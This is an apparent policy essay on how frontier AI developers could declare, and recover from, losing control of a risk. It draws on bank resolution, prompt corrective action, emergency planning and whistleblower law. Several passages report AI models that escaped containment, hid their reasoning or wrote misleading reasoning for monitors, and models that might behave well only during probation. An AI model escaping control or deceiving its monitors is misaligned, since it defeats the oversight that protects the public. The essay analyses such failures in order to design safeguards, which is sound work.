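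The authority takes over if neither new investors nor any other measure is likely to prevent the bank's failure in time, and if the public interest requires it. It can then sell the bank, move its sound parts to a temporary bank or make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses. The aim is to keep essential services running throughout.

On June 6, 2017, the board of Banco Popular in Spain told the European Central Bank that the bank was likely to fail, and the central bank agreed the same day. By the next morning, the resolution authority had wiped out the shareholders and some bondholders and sold the bank to Santander for one euro, and the branches opened as usual. The authority could act overnight because it had prepared a plan and already approached possible buyers.

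Banco Popular's managers did report that their bank was failing, even though their shareholders lost everything as a result. But withdrawals had nearly exhausted the bank's cash, so staying silent would have gained the managers perhaps a day. An AI developer could gain months by hiding a problem.

The European process also leaves room for discretion. Later that month, the central bank declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region to be failing. The resolution authority decided that the public interest didn't require it to step in, and Italy used billions of euros of public money to wind them up.

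American law is meant to make bank supervisors act earlier. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which ties a supervisor's response to a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. Banks must meet several capital ratios, and the table uses the simplest, capital as a share of assets.

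| Level | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Supervisor must take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or replace managers |
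| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Supervisor must normally put it into the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

### Did the fixed triggers work?

The threat of consequences seems to have made banks more careful. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that weaker banks raised their capital ratios after the law changed, without taking offsetting credit risks.

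The triggers did less well in the financial crisis. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that every bank that failed after going through the process for low capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. The comparison can't show what would have happened without the rule, and people the auditors consulted thought the rule still helped supervisors close banks in an orderly way.

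The main weakness was using capital as the measure, because a bank's capital falls only when it records its losses, which may be long after the loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until it collapsed, so the process never began. The auditors recommended adding earlier warning signs.

A fixed rule can thus overcome a supervisor's reluctance to act, but it can't make up for an indicator that moves too late. For AI, a trigger based on harm would fire too late, just as one based on recorded losses does. Triggers based on whether the safeguards work should fire earlier, if the tests of those safeguards are good.

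### Resolution for an AI developer

When a developer declares and then fails to fix the problem, the law could let a resolution authority appoint an administrator to take control of the affected model, though not necessarily the whole company. Two suitable triggers would be a control emergency that lasts more than 30 days and any general emergency. At shareholders' expense, the administrator would keep the dangerous model isolated, move customers to older models and pay security and monitoring staff before anyone else.

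Banks have to help authorities plan for their failure, and developers should too. A developer's plan would list where the model weights are, which customers can't lose service, which older model could replace each newer one, and which employees the administrator would need. The developer would also set aside enough money to pay for several months of security.

The law should stop suppliers from cancelling their contracts with a developer that makes the declaration. Resolution rules briefly prevent a failing bank's trading partners from cancelling contracts just because it has entered resolution. An AI developer may need similar protection, since it could lose its computing power if it defaults on its cloud contracts, and its monitoring systems run on the same computers.

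However, a bank's buyer can solve the problem by adding capital, whereas selling an uncontrolled model to a rival would not bring it under control. The administrator could therefore sell the customer contracts but should keep the model. The administrator would also depend heavily on the company's engineers, who could resign. For both reasons, resolution should be a last resort.

### Harsher consequences, fewer declarations

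Any of these measures makes declaring more expensive. In the earlier example with a safe harbour and a penalty for concealment, the developer expected to lose $20 billion by declaring and $30 billion by keeping quiet, so it declared. Suppose stopping all its frontier work would cost another $15 billion, and stopping only the affected work another $5 billion.

| Design | Cost of declaring | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper course |
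|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt of all frontier work | 20 + 15 = $35 billion | $30 billion | Silence |
| Graded response: only the affected work stops at first | 20 + 5 = $25 billion | $30 billion | Declaring |
| Halt of all frontier work, with $10 billion in compensation | 20 + 15 − 10 = $25 billion | $30 billion | Declaring |

The automatic halt, which looks like the toughest design, stops nothing in this example because the company never declares. It would work if companies couldn't hide the problem. If outside assessors raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of silence would be 0.60 × $150 billion = $90 billion, and the company would declare under any of the three designs.

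A graded response resembles prompt corrective action. The affected work stops at once, and stronger measures follow if the company misses deadlines or another barrier fails. This approach may start with too small a step and then escalate too slowly.

Compensating developers for a full halt would give them a reason to declare, but a company that is falling behind its competitors might declare to get paid for pausing. Compensation should therefore cover only running costs such as salaries, security and computing contracts, and only after an assessor confirms the company's finding. A levy on all frontier developers could fund it, much as banks fund deposit insurance.

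Protection from rivals could replace some of the money. While the company was halted, its rivals would have to pass the test it had failed before they could release anything more capable than the halted model. This would reduce the company's losses and might also reveal the same flaw at other developers. But it would let any developer delay all the others by making a declaration, so each rival's restriction should end as soon as that rival passes.

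The graded response is the best starting point while outsiders can see so little, with an automatic wider halt only in a general emergency. This would tempt some executives to describe a general emergency as something milder, so the published triggers should determine how an emergency is classified.

### What rivals should do

Rivals that receive the technical details should test their own models at once and publish whether they found the same flaw, ideally within a week. They could also lend the company experts and computers. They should not automatically have to stop all their work, since their safeguards may be sound, but a rival that can't pass the test should make its own declaration.

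In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with other developers, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) had already suggested that frontier companies agree on safety principles, and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

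### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way for people to keep control of their own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold.

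Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. A good score is hard to fake because a model can't predict unseen text well by accident, and perplexity doesn't depend on a particular exam that developers can train for.

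Perplexity is an awkward measure of danger, though. Companies would have to use the same secret text and units. Two models with equal scores might differ greatly in what they can do with tools or with more time to reason. Perplexity also isn't useful for comparing models with people, because people are worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models, as Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022.

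The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more promising because outsiders could test that safeguard. A declaration would also fit well into this system, because if Merrow announced that it couldn't contain a model at a certain threshold, other developers at that threshold would have to show that they could contain theirs.

Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". That gives OpenAI some standing to ask other developers to accept the same disadvantage, but those developers have little reason to agree without an inspector and a penalty.

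### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made its own conduct depend partly on its rivals'. Version 3.0 of its policy covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
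| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic worries most about a situation between the first two, in which a careless competitor is about level with it. Neither promise to delay applies there. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

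A competitor's declaration could release Anthropic from its duty to delay just when caution matters most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models that they can show to be safe, so Anthropic has to match the others' protection. If one competitor then declares that it has lost control of its risk, not every competitor can still make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic's duty lapses. Anthropic could fix this by not counting any competitor that has made such a declaration and halted its work.

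### Would a halt help less careful developers?

Anthropic's worry that a lone halt would let the least careful developers set the pace applies mainly to long or open-ended halts. If a careful developer is four months ahead of a careless one, it would still be ahead after a six-week halt but two months behind after a six-month one. The worry is also weaker if the company halts only one model and its safety researchers can keep working on others.

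A company that has just made this declaration is in a weak position to make this argument, because it has admitted that it isn't controlling a risk. It may still be more careful than its rivals, but someone else should judge that. Anthropic accepts the broader point, writing that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

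### Emergency plans

Governments need to prepare their part of the response in advance. China's 2025 national emergency plan, for example, lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Official guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

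A declaration would belong in the early-warning phase, since it reports a danger before it causes harm. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and measures to prepare for catastrophes remain underdeveloped. They recommend that China require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already contains "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release.

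Zhang and colleagues liken their focus to fireproofing buildings rather than adding fire escapes, so their proposal covers the first two phases better than the response. A response plan would have to name the official who takes charge, the powers that official may use and the experts on call. It should also explain how hospitals and other essential users would switch models. The EU's code of practice helps a little with timing because it asks developers to estimate when they may exceed their highest current risk tier, so that authorities can prepare.

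Governments and developers should practise the plan every year. A drill could measure how long a company takes to find and stop every copy of a chosen model, so that everyone learns before an emergency if it takes two days.

### Standing down

The company withdraws its declaration when an assessor confirms that it has met the condition it published at the start. Work should restart in stages, much as OpenAI's did after its August pause. OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, expanded its monitoring and gathered evidence from smaller training runs before resuming its largest one. But it didn't publish the standard that the evidence had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence was good enough.

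A company that makes the declaration could begin with a small training run offline, then resume full training, then let more staff use the model, and only then release it. Before each stage, it should give an assessor the kind of structured safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September. A failure at any stage would send the company back at least one stage.

One good result shouldn't be enough to show that the company has regained control. When an American bank becomes undercapitalised, its parent company must guarantee the recovery plan until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. How long an AI developer has to wait should depend on how often the failure used to happen. If a model had been escaping about once every ten days, a month without an escape would happen by luck only about 5% of the time (*e*<sup>−3</sup>). If it had been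 escaping once every two months, it would take six months without an escape to reach the same confidence, unless the company could test the model more intensively.

Government orders also need to be temporary. An emergency order could expire after 14 days unless an official renews it with written reasons, and the company should be able to appeal it in court. Restrictions on a rival should end when that rival passes its test, even if the declaring company is still halted.

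The extra monitoring should continue for some months after the halt ends, because a model that recognises a probation period may behave well until it is over.

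## When employees speak and the company does not

If a company never makes a declaration, its employees may still tell outsiders that something is wrong. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many staff no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

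OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company said in its reply whether its internal models were within its published limits. Anthropic paused general releases six days later, though it may have decided to do so before the report appeared.

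Staff had spoken more openly in July, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They saw a real risk that AI would soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

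The letter is a general warning, since it mentions no specific model, limit or failed safeguard. It is also hardly whistleblowing, because a chief executive signed it. But it shows that employees of rival companies will sign a letter about a shared worry when their bosses sign it too. Mills's sources made much more specific claims, but spoke anonymously.

### Revealing a finding or disputing one

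An employee may reveal that the company has privately concluded it has lost control of a risk, or may disagree with the company's belief that the risk is under control. Outsiders should treat these reports differently, because the first is evidence of what the company concluded and the second is evidence of what the employee believes.

In April 1994, the heads of the big American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A paralegal had secretly copied internal documents belonging to one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, and within weeks newspapers were quoting them. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive. The document proved that he had written this, regardless of who had copied it or why.

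An employee with similar documents from an AI developer could prove that the developer had reached a finding, when it did so and who knew, though not that the finding was correct. But a developer that has concluded it cannot show it controls its risk should already have declared this, so a regulator could demand a declaration without first settling whether the finding is correct.

The dispute before the Challenger disaster is an example of honest disagreement. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. If one of the engineers had called a journalist that night, the call would have proved only that a well-placed expert disagreed with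 the company. Engineers on large projects often object to things that turn out fine, so someone independent would have had to look at the data on the seals to judge whether this objection was right.

| | The employee reveals a finding | The employee disputes the company's view |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The company believes, or has been told by its own experts, that it has lost control | A qualified person thinks that the company is wrong |
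| What it leaves open | Whether the finding is correct | Whether the employee or the company is right |
| Best evidence | Dated memos, test results, minutes | Raw data that an outsider can check |
| Best response | The regulator demands a declaration | An outside assessor reviews the evidence quickly |

Most of what Mills reported was disagreement, such as complaints from several employees that executives were out of touch with the danger. The claim about internal tests is closer to a revelation, because the companies ran those tests and have the results. The companies' records could prove what the results were, which an anonymous summary can't do.

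Neither kind of report can replace a declaration, because an employee can't speak in the company's name, stop a training run or commit the company to a condition for restarting it. An employee could probably supply five of the eleven items that a declaration should contain: the risk, the models, the evidence, the trend and the dissent. A regulator could then ask the company for the rest.

### Channels inside the companies

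OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Employees can report either kind of issue to the Compliance team, or anonymously through a reporting line that lets Compliance reply without learning who they are. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of cases.

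The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Compliance reviews the concern with experts, and may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is meant to check that the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. An employee who doubts that the company's monitoring works is therefore entitled to less than one who reports a colleague for fraud. A deliberate breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, but a safeguard can fail without anyone breaking a rule.

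The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, judged OpenAI's expanded Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. However, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no appeal process for employees and nothing that made the promise of protection legally binding. At that time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

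Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic expanded the channels in February 2026 and gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

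The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves Risk Reports, so a complaint that a rating is too low could go to someone who approved it. Kaplan signed the July letter and evidently cares about the danger, but nobody should judge complaints about their own decisions. Version 3.0 of the policy may also have made the channel less useful, because there are fewer breaches to report when the company has committed itself to less.

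### Danger that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which may not include running a dangerous test. Unlike most states, New York also protects people who report dangers.

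*California SB 53* (2025), which also sets the state's deadlines for incident reports, partly closes this gap. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with similar duties who has the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

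LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear which employees count as responsible for these risks. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but a late amendment removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The danger must also reach the law's threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. LawAI worries that people will stay quiet because they can't calculate whether a risk is that large.

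The law better protects an employee who reveals the company's own finding than one who disagrees with the company. A developer that has privately concluded it has lost control, but keeps telling the public that the risk is low, is probably breaking SB 53's ban on materially false statements, and any employee may report that to the authorities. If the company believes what it tells the public, an employee who disagrees has no breach to report and must rely on the narrower protection for safety staff.

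SB 53 protects employees fairly well once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, about what Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. LawAI notes that the attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

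The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a danger may be illegal in Europe even though it would be legal in most of the United States. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

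The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, and officials can send them questions through it. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would probably not stop a Californian employer from firing them for it.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger does not meet California's threshold of 50 victims. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. It was not yet law when they wrote on August 20, 2026.

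### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in early October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

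Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing materials, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if OpenAI now dismisses people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, its staff can only guess what is allowed.

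Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be accurate if the three broke a written rule that OpenAI had not been enforcing. Neither account describes a whistleblower's report to an authority, since the researchers say they were simply doing their jobs.

SB 53 covers reports to government and to certain people inside the company, and OpenAI's policy promises not to punish good-faith reports to outside authorities. Neither covers reports to an outside assessor such as METR, and OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee could therefore lose their job for telling an assessor too much, even though the assessor may be the outsider best able to understand the problem. Companies that let assessors in should put in writing what staff may tell assessors, and the law should protect anyone who stays within those terms.

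Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face itself disclosed the July breach and outside researchers exposed the agents' use of a German wiki. The claim is much closer to true for models that only staff use. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that later in October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed.

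### What happens to people who report

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, a larger share than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

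Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, such as its detailed billing records, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The SEC has had its own reward programme since 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In the year to September 2024, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 whistleblowers.

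Copying this formula would do little for AI. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, and if the danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues, but other employees can't count on the same outcome.

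It would make more sense to compensate employees for the pay and shares they lose by speaking out, once an independent reviewer confirms that the company could not show that it controlled its risk. A levy on frontier developers could fund this. Employees would then have much less to lose, and a warning would not become a way to get rich.

Reporting inside the company first seems to be risky. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's programme in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had gone to their employer first, as had 95% of those who suffered retaliation. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, people who reported internally would have faced retaliation about six times as often as the rest:

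(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

This figure is rough because the two percentages describe different groups. Part of the explanation is that a company can't punish somebody it doesn't know about. But the law made the problem worse in 2018, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the main protection against retaliation for reporting securities violations does not cover people who have told only their employer. AIWI advises AI workers to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

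Companies still benefit from hearing bad news early. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later, so a safety officer who receives no complaints probably has reason to worry.

Employees who speak publicly can also influence lawmakers without a formal channel. In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill motivated largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to people cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

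### Letting safety staff force a review

Whistleblower protection helps people after they have taken a risk. A stronger design would give safety staff a recognised power to use as part of their job. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with its September guidelines, which let each senior reviewer veto a training run. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Anthropic has not announced a similar power for staff.

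One option is a named safety officer with a personal duty to declare. British banks must already appoint a similar officer for money laundering, who receives staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. An officer who has good grounds for suspicion and fails to report can go to prison. This gives the officer a strong reason to resist pressure from above, but also to report almost everything, and the agency receives more than 850,000 reports a year.

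An AI safety officer could issue far fewer false alarms if the officer's duty to raise the alarm applied only when the evidence met a published trigger. The company would still choose and pay the officer, so it might pick someone agreeable. To make that harder, the company should need an independent body's consent to dismiss the officer and should have to tell the regulator why.

A second option is to let a set number of safety staff force a review by signing a request. Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff who see the same evidence. If the risk is out of control, each has a 50% chance of concluding this and signing. If the risk is under control, each has a 10% chance of signing by mistake. The table gives the chance of a review if they judge independently. In the last column, fear of retaliation stops half of the worried staff from signing.

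| Signatures needed | Review if the risk is out of control | Review if the risk is under control | Review if the risk is out of control and half of the worried staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 4% | 59% |
| 10 | 59% | Below 0.01% | 1% |

If one signature were enough, the company would be under review nearly all the time. Requiring ten would miss many real problems. Five works well in this example, but fear of signing would by itself cut the success rate from 99% to 59%.

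Much of that fear comes from having to go first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a remedy for similar situations. Here, each worried employee would give a signed statement to a trusted outsider, who would keep it sealed until enough other employees had submitted theirs. The company would learn nothing about an employee who turned out to be alone, and nobody would have to come forward first.

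Colleagues' judgments aren't fully independent. If all 20 rely on the same flawed test, they may all be wrong together, and five friends on one team might persuade each other. The rules could require signatures from at least three teams. Even then, a request alone would justify a review but not a declaration, because five people out of 20 are a minority and a declaration has to report what the company has found.

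The review should be fast. An outside assessor with access to the evidence could have seven days to decide whether the company can show that the named risk is within its limit. If the assessor decides it can't, the company should have to declare that it no longer controls the risk. If the company refuses, the regulator should publish the assessor's conclusion. This would also deal with a company that already knows it has lost control, because the assessor would find the internal memos showing that it knew.

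The safety officer and the staff should both have these powers. The officer can act within hours, and the staff can act if the officer won't.

### Leaks, false alarms and other motives

Under this design, employees with a right to speak take their evidence to an assessor who already has clearance rather than to a newspaper, which should ease any worry companies have about employees giving away secrets. People are probably more likely to turn to journalists when they have nowhere else to go. The law should protect them if they do, but only as a last resort, as in Europe, because a journalist may not realise that attackers could learn from a detail which safeguard is weak.

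False alarms would be tolerable if they led only to a review. With a 4% error rate and monthly assessments, a sound company would face an unnecessary review about once every two years. Staff who lost a review should need new evidence to request another. Without this rule, a few people could take up much of the assessors' time, just as two people sent more than half of the SEC's tips in one year.

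Employees may also have motives other than safety. They may hold a grudge against a manager, be about to join a rival, or think that nobody should build advanced AI. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an employee could also bet on the price falling, although insider trading law already forbids that.

An employee's motive matters less when other people can check the evidence. An assessor can ignore a grudge if the employee hands over a test that anyone with access can repeat. But if the employee offers only a judgement that the model seems untrustworthy, the assessor has reason to ask who else shares it. Many employees also own shares in their company, which gives most of them a motive to keep quiet. Someone who speaks anyway is risking their own money, which makes the warning more credible.

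The staff who remain may also be less worried about the danger than those who left. If five of 20 safety staff resign because they are worried, five of the remaining 15 are less likely to sign, although the danger hasn't changed. People who leave should therefore keep the right to sign for a year afterward, at least about the models they worked on.
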